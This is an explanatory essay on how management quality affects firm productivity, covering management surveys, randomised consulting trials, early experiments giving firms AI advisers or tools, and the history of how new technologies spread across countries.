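Competition improves management by driving badly managed firms out of business and giving the survivors more reason to improve. But the effect in the World Management Survey is modest. When competition in an industry, as measured by profit margins, rises by one standard deviation, the average firm's management score rises by 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.11 when firms are weighted by size.

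Competition also moves workers and customers to better-managed firms. In the United States, a firm that scores one standard deviation higher on management has about 268 more employees, compared with 69 in southern Europe. Tariffs and strict employment laws are associated with a weaker link between management and size. The employment-weighted US score is 0.90 standard deviations above the survey average, and 0.40 of that comes from better-managed firms being larger. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *The International Empirics of Management*, which used Census-style surveys in 14 countries. The link was strong in Denmark and the United States, and weakest in Russia and Pakistan.

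Firms owned and run by a family score much worse on management, on average, than family-owned firms run by an outsider. Government-owned organisations also score low, mainly because they promote by time served and seldom deal with persistent underperformers. Firms with better-educated managers and workers score higher.

These are mostly associations, but the Census researchers had two better tests of causation. Michigan and Indiana passed right-to-work laws in 2012, which weakened unions by banning compulsory membership or dues. Plants there began to tie pay, promotion and dismissal more closely to performance, compared with plants in neighbouring states. The estimated gain in TFP was 1.6 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other test compared counties that won a large new plant with counties that narrowly lost it. Management improved at existing plants in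 the winning counties, but only in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry. This suggests that management practices spread when managers change jobs.

### Correlation and cause

Scur and colleagues found that in all 14 countries, firms with higher management scores were larger, more productive, more profitable and more likely to export. They caution that these correlations do not establish a cause. A successful firm may have the money and time to organise itself better, or skilled staff may produce both good management and good results.

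Without adjustments, an American plant whose management score is one standard deviation higher produces 26 percent more per worker. Among plants in the same industry with similar machinery, materials and staff education, the difference is 3.6 percent. Among plants followed from 2010 to 2015, those that raised their score by one standard deviation gained only 1.4 percent. These percentages are of total output, and the gain in value added, which excludes materials, would be larger. Noise distorts estimates based on changes the most, so 1.4 percent is probably too low. But even that figure could include the effect of a new boss who improved several things at once, so the best evidence for the 10 percent assumption is experimental.

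### What the scores imply for AI

Most of the practices in these surveys are simple. Managers choose a few production figures and review them often, set targets that workers know about, and promote people who do the job well. Scur and colleagues call the practices "relatively uncontroversial", and the scoring grid is on the World Management Survey's website. Yet many factories don't follow them, including some whose sister plants do. The measured gap is large even though the general answer is public, so an AI that only supplied that answer would add little.

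AI could still help with the management practices that are hard to keep up. Managers often do not know how well their own firm is managed, according to the policy summary by Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, and an AI with access to production records could tell them. *When formal management practices meet informal governance*, a paper on family ownership in British firms, argues that formally adopting a practice brings no immediate benefit and that its value depends on carrying it out repeatedly. Software can check the defect count every morning even when staff lose interest or leave, which might slow the 12.9 percent annual decay in management practices.

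Other practices depend on authority. An owner who wants a son to run the firm already knows there are better candidates, or could easily find out. The same is true of a company whose union contract requires promotion by seniority.

If better management raises TFP by 10 percent per standard deviation, moving a firm from the 10th percentile of management to the 90th would raise its TFP by about 28 percent. That is a lot for a change that needs few new machines, but closing the whole productivity gap would nearly double TFP. The estimate excludes decisions about which products to make or which markets to enter, where superior judgement might be worth more, because the survey does not cover them.

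## Experiments that taught firms to manage better

To find out whether better management causes higher productivity, economists have given management advice to some firms and withheld it from similar ones, usually choosing the firms at random. The best-known experiment, in cotton mills near Mumbai, is the source of the 10 percent figure that Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen used.

### The mills near Mumbai

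*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 17 firms that weave cotton cloth. To find them, the consulting firm Accenture telephoned 66 suitable firms in two towns and offered free advice, paid for by Stanford University and the World Bank (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010, an early draft). Thirty-four were interested, and 17 of those accepted the one condition, that senior managers spend a day a week with the consultants.

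These were established businesses, typically about 20 years old, with an average of 270 workers and $13 million in assets. Yet most plants had months of surplus yarn in several places, often with no proper storage system, and many firms had not taken basic steps such as labelling their stock, as Verhoogen (2017) notes in lecture slides on the experiment. The firms scored 2.60 on the World Management Survey's scale, close to the Indian average and almost the same as firms that did not take part.

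The economists randomly chose which plants would get the full service, in which consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers fix them. The control plants got only the month of diagnosis, which the economists needed to collect data. Because this gave the control plants some help too, the comparison may understate what the full service was worth. The consultants introduced routines for running the machines, checking quality, controlling stock, planning, handling orders and managing staff. For example, plants began to record defects and machine downtime and hold daily factory meetings. Hardly any of these changes needed new equipment.

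Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. They turned out less faulty cloth, ran more efficiently and kept less yarn in stock. Within three years the firms had also opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues put the extra first-year profit of a typical firm at $325,000. The consulting would have cost up to $250,000 per firm at market prices (the researchers paid an academic rate of $75,000), so it would have paid for itself in about nine months. The profit figure is less certain than the productivity figure, since the 2010 draft put the extra profit at $500,000 on a productivity gain of 15 percent. Twenty plants is a small sample, but the owners copied the new routines to their other plants, which supports the result.

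The jump in profits makes it hard to believe that these mills were messy for a good reason. Some economists had suspected that mills like these were, because where wages are low, repairing faulty cloth may cost less than preventing faults. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, offers a different explanation, which it calls speculative. Recording defects and downtime was common practice, and owners who did not do it apparently did not think it would raise profits. Many had never heard of rarer practices such as daily meetings or limits on stock.

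Other owners agreed with the advice but did not act on it. Several directors told the researchers they intended to adopt a practice but had not found the time. In other firms, the directors were relatives who disagreed about whether a change would be profitable, or had fallen out over something else, and nobody could make a decision.

### Nine years later

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back to the mills nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants did. The most common reasons people gave for dropping practices included a manager leaving and the directors lacking time.

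This decay is slower than survey data had suggested. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen estimated a rate of 12.9 percent a year, which would have left a plant that made no further effort with only 29 percent of its improvement after nine years. Some of the mills presumably did make an effort. The practices had spread widely within firms, but very little from one firm to another. The follow-up measured practices, not performance, so nobody knows how much of the 17 percent gain was left.

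### Cheaper advice for smaller firms

Few small businesses could pay $250,000 for advice. In the Mexican state of Puebla, 432 firms with an average of 14 workers applied for subsidised consulting. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, randomly chose 150 to receive it. A local consultant spent four hours a week with each firm for a year. The market price was about $12,000, and the smallest firms paid a tenth of it. Owner and consultant picked the topics together, so one firm might work on its accounts while another decided where to open its next shop.

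After a year, productivity in these firms was a fifth of a standard deviation higher than in the control group. Profits also rose, but that result depends on how the researchers handle outliers, and neither sales nor employment had measurably changed. Over the next five years, however, social security records show 57 percent more employees in the firms that had received consulting, and a total wage bill 72 percent higher. Bruhn and colleagues find these numbers plausible but stress that much smaller effects also fit the data. Most of the firms were tiny, so hiring even one or two people was a large percentage increase. Most of the owners had no management training, and two of the consulting firms said in interviews that their clients had been working from day to day without clear goals.

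Colombia's government tried two forms of management consulting on 159 makers of car parts, which had 59 workers on average. Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, randomly divided the firms into three sets of 53. Consultants from a local non-profit diagnosed every firm's problems. They then gave each firm in the first set 500 hours of individual consulting, which cost about $29,000 per firm. Firms in the second set had joint sessions in groups of three to eight from the same region, which cost about $10,500 per firm. The third set got only the diagnosis.

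Both kinds of consulting improved management by about the same amount. Control firms used 56 percent of the researchers' 141 listed practices, and firms that received consulting used 8 to 10 percentage points more. But only the joint sessions clearly improved business results. Over three to four years they raised sales by 28 to 33 percent, while the 5 to 13 percent gain from individual consulting could have been due to chance.

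*Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) followed the same firms through government records, some of which run to 2024. By then a quarter of the control firms had closed. Firms that had attended the joint sessions were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to survive, and none of them closed after 2018. Their annual sales were 55 percent higher than those of the control group, and their profits were 48 percent higher. Survival improved most among firms that had started with the worst management. About six in ten such firms in the control group survived, compared with 92 percent of those in the joint sessions. The long-run estimates for individual consulting were about half as large and were not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the estimates for the joint sessions.

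The joint sessions may therefore have seemed better only by luck. If they really were better, it was probably because the firms learned from each other. A year later, 54 percent were still in occasional contact with others from their group. Firms tended to improve the same practices as the rest of their group, but having a member who was already very good at a practice did not help the others adopt it. This suggests that they were working things out together more than copying the best firm in the group.

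Some of the gain came from decisions that management scores don't measure. *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance and jobs*, a World Bank blog post by McKenzie, describes a rubber parts maker that was losing its home market to mass producers in China. The consulting helped its managers think through a new strategy. They concentrated on parts for particular car models, where they could compete on quality, and began selling them in Ecuador and Central America, where people drive similar cars. A decade later, firms from the joint sessions were about 10 percentage points more likely than control firms to be exporting.

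Consulting can also fail. Another Colombian programme offered intensive consulting to raise exports and productivity, and the government hoped it would help 200 firms in 13 sectors, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Maximising management consulting*. Iacovone and colleagues report that the programme's effects were zero or negative. Bruhn and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which individual consulting for very small businesses did harm at first and had no effect later.

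The cheapest approach is to teach owners in a classroom. McKenzie (2021), in *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries*, pooled the first randomised trials with newer ones and found that training raises profits and sales by 5 to 10 percent on average. Most of the first trials had found no statistically significant effect on either, and many people concluded that training did not work. A gain of 5 to 10 percent is easy to miss in a small trial because small firms' profits vary so much.

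Owners can also bring in someone who already has the skill. Anderson and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, randomly assigned small firms in Nigeria to one of four kinds of help with finance and marketing: training, consulting, help to hire a worker with the skill, or help to pay an outside professional to do the task. According to the abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, hiring and outsourcing both beat training, and did at least as well as consulting at half the cost. Owners who learn bookkeeping must still find time to do the books every week, which hiring a bookkeeper spares them.

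### American methods and American machines in Italy

The longest record comes from the 1950s. As part of the Marshall Plan, the United States paid for managers of small and medium-sized Italian firms to visit and study American factories. It also subsidised loans for advanced American machines. Firms in five regions could apply for the trips, the machines or both. In 1952, after firms had applied, the American government unexpectedly cut the budget, and only applicants in five smaller provinces got what they had asked for.

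Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared these firms with others that had applied for the same thing and missed out. Location decided who took part, so this was not a randomised trial, but the two groups were similar before the cut. Their balance sheets cover 15 years after the programme, a far longer period than most experiments cover.

Giorcelli reports in Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* that firms that sent managers to America were 15 percent more productive than the comparison firms within a year and 49 percent more productive after 15 years. After the first year, their productivity therefore grew a little under 2 percent a year faster than that of the comparison firms. Ninety percent of them were still in business after 15 years, compared with 68 percent of the others. More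 than 90 percent adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them after 15.

The machines had a smaller effect, although they could produce the same output as European ones in less than half the time. A draft version, Giorcelli (2016), estimates that they raised productivity by 8.7 percent after five years and 19.8 percent after ten, with no further increase after that. Firms that received both the training and the machines gained more than the sum of the two separate gains. The machines mainly helped firms that were already productive, probably because badly run factories could not keep expensive machines busy or in repair. The training mainly helped firms that were behind, particularly the larger ones.

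Giorcelli measures productivity from revenue, so some of the gain could come from higher prices. In the draft, accounting for firms' power to raise prices made the estimates smaller but didn't change the pattern. Better-run firms also found it easier to borrow and invested more in equipment. The trips to America therefore started a process that took many years and depended on borrowed money.

Other Italian firms hardly benefited. Giorcelli suggests that they may not have known about the new methods, may have credited the successful firms' growth to something else, or may not have known how to copy them. The firms that had learned the methods had no reason to tell competitors. Their managers did not spread the methods by changing jobs either, since 88 percent of those who had been to America were still at the same firm 15 years later. That managers stayed may also be why the practices lasted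 much better in Italy than in the Indian mills, which lost the routines when managers left.

### Why good advice goes unused

In most of these cases the owner needed convincing, but in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes footballs for much of the world, the obstacle was the workers. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues designed a new die, the metal tool that workers use to stamp a ball's panels out of sheets of artificial leather. It wasted less of this main raw material by fitting more panels on each sheet. They gave the die to a randomly chosen set of firms. Nearly all stood to save money by using it, but fifteen months later very few were doing so.

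The researchers suspected that the way firms paid their cutters discouraged use of the new die. Most cutters earned a fixed sum per piece, so they gained nothing by saving leather and would have earned less at first, while the die slowed them down. Some told the owner that the die was no good. To test this explanation, the researchers picked a random subset of the firms and offered one cutter and one printer in each about a month's wages if they showed the owner that they could use the new tools. Significantly more of these firms then adopted the die.

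The payment was trivial next to the savings, and any owner could have offered it. The owners apparently did not realise that their workers had a reason to mislead them. Better reasoning would not have helped an owner who relied on the cutters' reports, or an AI adviser with the same information.

Disbelief is harder to overcome when people think they are already doing well. Iacovone and colleagues report that Colombian firms scored 2.50 on the World Management Survey in 2014, while their managers rated them at 3.76. American managers overrated their firms much less, giving them 3.57 when the survey score was 3.32. Managers who see no problem will not look for a consultant, and those who recognize a problem may be unable to tell good consultants from bad, afford them, or risk the money on an uncertain result.

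The shortage of time in the Indian mills was partly a problem of trust. Only members of the owning family held senior posts, because owners feared that outsiders would steal. A plant manager with control over purchasing might, for example, buy yarn from a friend at an inflated price and take a share. Every plant therefore needed a trusted relative to run it, and the relatives were busy. The best predictor of a firm's size was the number of men in the family. The best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

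Competition did not drive the bad mills out of business because a well-run mill that cannot expand takes few customers from its rivals. New firms could have taken customers from the bad mills, but starting a mill cost millions of dollars. Advice to delegate is good only if courts, auditors or something else makes stealing risky. In the 2010 draft, Bloom and colleagues treat the owners' fears of theft as reasonable.

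### How much the advice was worth

The Indian gain of 17 percent is large for five months' work, and the mills achieved it without changing their staffing levels, investment or range of cloth. But measured in logarithms, it closes at most a tenth of India's 90–10 gap in TFP, which is more than 5 to 1. The Italian gain of 49 percent, which took 15 years, would close about a quarter of that gap, or about three-fifths of Syverson's American gap of 1.92 to 1.

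The larger gains in sales and employment mostly reflect firms' growth. The Colombian firms that had attended the joint sessions sold 55 percent more, partly because they employed more people and partly because more of them survived (Iacovone and colleagues count a closed firm's sales as zero). Their output per worker rose by 11 to 14 percent in the first few years, which was not statistically different from zero.

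Competent outside advice in these trials usually raised a firm's productivity by 0 to 20 percent within a few years, and by more only where firms kept up the new practices for a decade or longer. No trial multiplied a firm's productivity. Most of the advice was ordinary, so the experiments did not test whether a consultant with much better judgment might have found larger gains, perhaps in decisions like the rubber manufacturer's move into exports.

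The results also come from firms that wanted help. The Mexican and Colombian firms applied for it, and the Indian ones gave up one day a week of their senior managers' time. In Italy, the eligible firms that did not apply were smaller and less productive on average than those that did. They may have had the most to learn, but someone would first have had to persuade them to take part.

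## Experiments that gave firms AI

The consultants in the earlier trials cost thousands of dollars per firm. An AI adviser costs almost nothing once built and can serve any number of firms at once. Since 2023, researchers have run similar trials with AI in place of the consultant, or with AI tools that people could use however they liked.

### An adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 at the 5th percentile to about $340 at the 95th.

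The trial lasted from May to November 2023 and began with three rounds of surveys. The researchers then randomly chose 322 owners, who could ask GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released that March, as many questions as they liked over WhatsApp. The researchers had given the model background on Kenyan businesses, so that it would suggest relatives and savings groups, not venture capital, to an owner who asked how to raise money. Each answer contained three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to read more about one. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide. Only one owner in the trial mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

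The performance index combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit. Over the two months of follow-up surveys, the average gain from the AI was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This interval rules out gains of about half a standard deviation, which AI had produced in experiments on writing and customer support, but not a gain as large as business training usually brings. Before the trial, 38 percent of the control group already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the comparison measures what a tailored adviser with regular reminders added to existing AI use.

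The average hides a split that the researchers had planned in advance to look for. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses were doing worse than the median at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, and those above the median may have gained over 15 percent. The loss is the firmer of the two results. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues correct for having tested several effects, which gives a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the AI had no effect.)

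Low and high performers asked about similar things, such as customers who did not pay or how to keep chickens healthy. They got similar answers and were about equally likely to make a change as a result. But the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups acted on different ones. Low performers more often cut prices or spent more on advertising, which loses money if price and publicity are not the problem. High performers more often made changes that suited their own business. One found an alternative source of power for blackouts. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* describes another who added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

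Otis and colleagues based this explanation on chat logs and survey answers that they analysed after the fact. In a February 2024 draft, they had instead concluded that low performers did worse because they sought help with harder problems. Judgement may also not be the only difference between high and low performers. An owner with no savings can cut a price but cannot buy new stock, so some low performers may have recognised the better suggestion but been unable to afford it.

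The Kenyan percentages are a poor forecast of what AI advice would achieve now, because GPT-4 is long out of date. A current model would probably give fewer generic answers, and it could prompt the owner for a shop's costs before suggesting a discount. If the harm came from bad suggestions mixed in with good ones, better advice would depend less on the owner's judgement, and the losses might disappear. But a newer model on WhatsApp would still have only the information the owner typed, and the owner would still have to carry out the advice.

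In Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*, David Holtz, one of the researchers, said that users need some expertise of their own to benefit, and that human coaches might make up for a lack of it. He puts the cost of the assistant at a few dollars per participant. At that price, even a small average gain would be worth having, provided that the weakest businesses did not end up worse off.

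### Startups that saw how others used AI

The Kenyan owners mostly asked for advice. A firm can also build AI into its own work, but must then decide where to use it. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied that decision in 515 startups in an online training programme run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025.

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes an experiment in which every startup got the same AI models, about $25,000 worth of credits and tools, and three hours of technical training a week. Only the weekly one-hour workshops were meant to differ. The 260 control firms got standard lessons on finding customers and testing ideas, while the 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised around AI. One of these was FazeShift, which handles unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, with a clerk moving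 data between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. FazeShift used AI for the whole process and left only the exceptions to people.

According to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, treated firms had found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control group by the end of the experiment, or 8.8 per firm against 6.1. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Treated firms also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to acquire paying customers, and had 1.9 times the control group's revenue. They planned to raise 39.5 percent less outside capital, and their demand for labour did not change.

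The researchers call the obstacle the mapping problem, meaning that a firm has to discover where in its production AI is worth using. People tend to start with the task in front of them, such as drafting emails, and may never look further. The benefit did not depend on the founders' technical backgrounds or on how far along the firm was at the start. In Kenya, by contrast, the owner's earlier success mattered a great deal.

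The revenue result is the least secure. The programme lasted about ten weeks, only a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the firms reported their own numbers. Startup revenues are also extremely uneven, so a few firms can create a large gap between groups. Suppose each group has 250 firms, of which 125 earn nothing, 100 earn $2,000 and 25 earn $40,000, for a total of $1.2 million. If five of the firms that earned nothing in one group instead earned $216,000 each, that group's revenue would be 1.9 times the other's, although 98 percent of its firms had done no better. As far as anyone can tell, the real gains were not that concentrated, but they were largest at the 90th percentile and above, where each group has only about 25 firms. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue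 to $40,000 during the programme.

The treatment does not seem to have increased the number of firms earning revenue. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides reports from the paper's appendix that 48.1 percent of control firms and 46.6 percent of treated firms had revenue. These figures are probably from the end of the programme, since about a third of firms had revenue at the start. If so, the whole difference in revenue between the groups arises because, among firms with revenue, treated firms earned about twice as much as control firms.

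*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan Kim and co-authors registered beforehand, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months later, which could not yet be known when the paper appeared in March 2026. The plan also mentions capping financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles to limit the influence of outliers. A cap at the 90th percentile would remove much of a gain that lies above it, so the multiple probably depends heavily on how the researchers treat the biggest earners.

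They also estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26 percent. This is the same result expressed per use, not independent support, because the treated firms found 2.7 more uses on average and 1.26^2.7 is about 1.9.

The fall in demand for capital has a similar weakness, because it measures how much founders expected to raise. One of the companies in the workshops, Ranger, had put off raising money by selling a service first. Founders who heard this may have lowered their fundraising targets because they admired the strategy, even if AI had not made their own firms cheaper to run.

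The treated firms probably earned more, since they also gained more customers, but the evidence that revenue nearly doubled is weak. There is much stronger evidence that a few hours of examples changed how firms used AI tools they all had, although the workshops encouraged founders to look for uses of AI and may have made them more willing to report them.

### Office workers with Copilot

The median startup in that trial had a team of four, so the founders could easily change how everyone worked, whereas employees of large companies rarely can. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran an experiment with 7,137 employees of 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's programs for email, documents and meetings. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they assigned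 the licences at random and measured behaviour from the software's records.

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Over six months, access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Many people with access seldom used it. For those who became regular users because of the licence (using it in at least half of the weeks), the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They replied to about as many conversations as before.

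People used Copilot most in meetings, usually to summarise what had been said, but the time they spent in meetings did not fall. They also did not complete significantly more documents. Regular users finished documents with several authors in about 25 percent less time, but other documents took as long as before.

Dillon and colleagues suggest two explanations for why Copilot did not change average meeting time. Meetings may have become more useful, so people put more work into them, which offset the time saved. Or meetings may have been harder to change than email, because a worker can change how she handles her inbox alone but needs everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. They favour the second explanation, partly because the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed. People with Copilot did become slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which a person can decide alone.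 However, a companion report from Microsoft, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose. The average of zero could therefore reflect real changes in both directions, which fits the first explanation better.

Coordination was also hard to test because the median worker had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence. Workers in the half of the sample with more such colleagues did not change their behaviour significantly more than the rest, but on average only 37 percent of their close colleagues had Copilot. The experiment did not test what happens when a whole department gets Copilot and its manager redesigns the work.

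It is unclear what people did with the time they saved. Regular users spent 0.8 hours less on email outside working hours, which is less than a quarter of their total saving. The data therefore do not support Rivaton's interpretation, in the opinion piece *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle?*, that most of the saved time went into working fewer evenings. Regular users also gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time during the working day, but the records do not show whether they produced more with it.

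Whether workers used Copilot depended heavily on their employer, among 66 firms that had all volunteered to try it early. Workers at the firm with the lowest use used it in 6 percent of weeks, and those at the firm with the highest in 75 percent. The firm alone explained 26 percent of the variation in use, compared with 12 percent for the worker's own earlier habits and under 5 percent for the industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in training or management that they could not measure. The management surveys found a similar pattern, with most of the variation lying between firms in the same industry.

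### Newer tools and unfinished trials

Copilot in 2024 could summarise and draft, while newer AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best evidence on how much difference this makes comes from software. In *Productivity effects across generations of AI coding tools*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers submitted by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents added and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

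The 180 percent increase in raw activity shrank to 50 percent in the number of projects and 30 percent at the stage closest to final output. This was not a randomised trial, and developers who adopt agents early may have been about to do more anyway. Still, the 30 percent gain is larger than most consultants achieved. Better tools evidently help a lot, but much of what they add does not reach the user of the software.

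For small businesses in poor countries, the trials that could update the Kenyan result have not reported yet:

| Trial | Who takes part | What they get | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala | An AI mentor on customers and demand, or nothing | Access was due to end in November 2026; the trial runs to the end of 2027 |
| Indonesia | 600 informal firms | An AI assistant, business software, both or neither | Final survey due in 2027 |
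| Tanzania | 3,000 self-employed people and aspiring entrepreneurs | A voice assistant, recorded lessons, both or neither | Access was due to end in July 2026; the trial runs to 31 December 2026 |

*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera and colleagues, 2026) may be the most informative trial because it tests advice and record-keeping separately. The business software tracks a firm's operations, and an adviser might do better in a firm that keeps proper records. The treated firms also get messages comparing them with others in their industry, since owners tend to overrate themselves, as the Colombian managers did. These messages will make it hard to tell how much of any gain over the control group comes from the AI. Comparing the firms given the AI assistant with those given the software avoids this problem if both groups get the same messages.

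The other two trials may be too small to settle much about income. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) tests an assistant that people in Tanzania could phone up to five times a month to ask questions in Kiswahili. The researchers expect about 300 completed interviews per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.23 standard deviations, but even the Kenyan high performers gained only an estimated 0.19. The Tanzanian researchers therefore treat income as exploratory and concentrate on borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence. The Ugandan trial, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), has 166 people in each group. By the same arithmetic, a single survey could detect only effects of about 0.3 or larger, though repeated surveys will help.

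### Advice, judgement and authority

What a firm gains from AI could be limited by how good the advice is, whether someone can pick out the useful part, and whether that person can change how the firm works. The Kenyan owners had full authority over their businesses and received similar advice, so the difference in their results points to judgement or money. The startup founders also had authority, but the researchers randomly varied what they knew about where to look. The startup trial is therefore better evidence that this kind of knowledge matters, whatever the true revenue gain was. The Copilot users had a useful tool but little power over their colleagues' time, and they mainly changed what they could change alone.

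None of these experiments gave some firms a better model than others while keeping everything else the same. That comparison would come closest to measuring what superior AI cognition is worth to a firm, and the coding data only approximate that comparison.

Judgement and knowing where to use AI are both cognitive skills, so a better AI could in principle supply them. It could discard its own bad suggestions, or study a firm's records and propose new uses for AI. The owner of a small shop could then let it set prices, which would prevent the owner's poor choices but also remove the owner's chance to catch the AI's mistakes. In a large firm, an AI could work out that half of the weekly meetings are unnecessary, but someone with authority over the attendees would still have to cancel them.

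## How long new technologies take to spread

The firms in the AI trials got their tools when they joined. Most firms and countries have had to wait for new technology, often for decades, and many then used it sparingly. If AI spreads the same way, a model that thinks better than people could exist for years before most of the world gains much from it.

### Arrival and use

The share of people or firms using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, because early versions are expensive and few people know what to do with them. It then rises quickly as prices fall and newcomers copy their neighbours, and flattens once nearly everyone who would benefit has the technology. A common formula is

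share of users = 1 / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

where t is the date, m is the date by which half have adopted, and r sets the speed. If r is 0.5 a year, the share climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about nine years. If r is 0.15, the climb takes 29 years.

Countries can differ in when a technology arrives and in how much of it they end up using. A country has a long adoption lag if its first tractor arrives 30 years after tractors were invented. It has a low intensity of use if it ends up with one tractor for every fifty farms while other countries have one per farm.

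Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured intensity of use as well as adoption lags for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a logarithmic chart, the number of telephone lines relative to national income, for example, follows much the same curve in every country, but some countries' curves lie further to the right and some lie lower. How far right a curve lies gives the adoption lag, and how low it lies gives the intensity of use. Dividing by national income adjusts for rich people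 buying more of most things. The curve flattens with time, so a country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have adopted recently. This lets Comin and Mestieri estimate a lag even where nobody recorded the first use.

The average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones (a group that includes Japan). Over two centuries, non-Western countries caught up in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Cotton spindles and steamships took far longer to reach poor countries than rich ones, but poor countries eventually used them about as much. Mobile phones and the internet reached nearly every country within a few years, but according to Comin's *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, the typical non-Western country used the internet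 only about a third as much as Western countries did.

In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country whose lag and intensity stay constant has an income of

income = c × I × e^(g × (t − D))

D is the lag, g is the growth rate at the frontier, I is a factor that rises with intensity of use, and c covers everything else. A country that gets every technology 20 years after another country, and uses it just as heavily, is 20 years of growth behind. If the frontier grows 2 percent a year, the leader is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as rich. A given fall in intensity reduces income by the same proportion however fast the frontier grows.

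Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000, so the gap grew by a factor of 3.9 (calculated from unrounded figures). When Comin and Mestieri put the estimated adoption lags and intensities of use into their model, the gap grew by a factor of 2.9, which they report as 75 percent of the actual increase (78 percent in logarithms). Adoption lags accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use drove it in the twentieth.

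This is an accounting result, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Their intensity measure includes anything that makes a country use less of a technology than its income predicts, including taxes, bad roads and a lack of credit. Some of these may also keep the country poor in other ways, in which case the accounting attributes those effects to technology too. Comin suspects the underlying cause is knowledge. Firms learn to use a new technology partly by using its predecessor, so early leaders keep getting further ahead, and leapfrogging, as when people adopt mobile phones without ever having landlines, is rare. Comin doubts that institutions are the cause, since they have become more alike across countries over the past century. But a smaller gap in institutions could still have a larger effect if modern technologies depend on them more than spindles did.

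The adoption lag for AI is already short. Kenyan shopkeepers were asking GPT-4 for advice within eight months of its release. A short lag creates only a small productivity gap while the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, but it would matter much more if AI sped up growth. At 20 percent a year, a two-year lag would create about as large a gap as a 20-year lag does at 2 percent. The owner of the best model could also lengthen everyone else's lag by refusing to sell it.

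Lasting gaps are more likely to come from differences in how much firms and countries use AI. If AI follows the twentieth-century pattern, nearly every country will have it, but the richest will use it several times as much, even after adjusting for income. Firms and countries with the same model would then gain very different amounts from it.

### Why the gains come late

Even firms that adopt a technology early may wait years to benefit. The economic historian Paul David described a well-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920.

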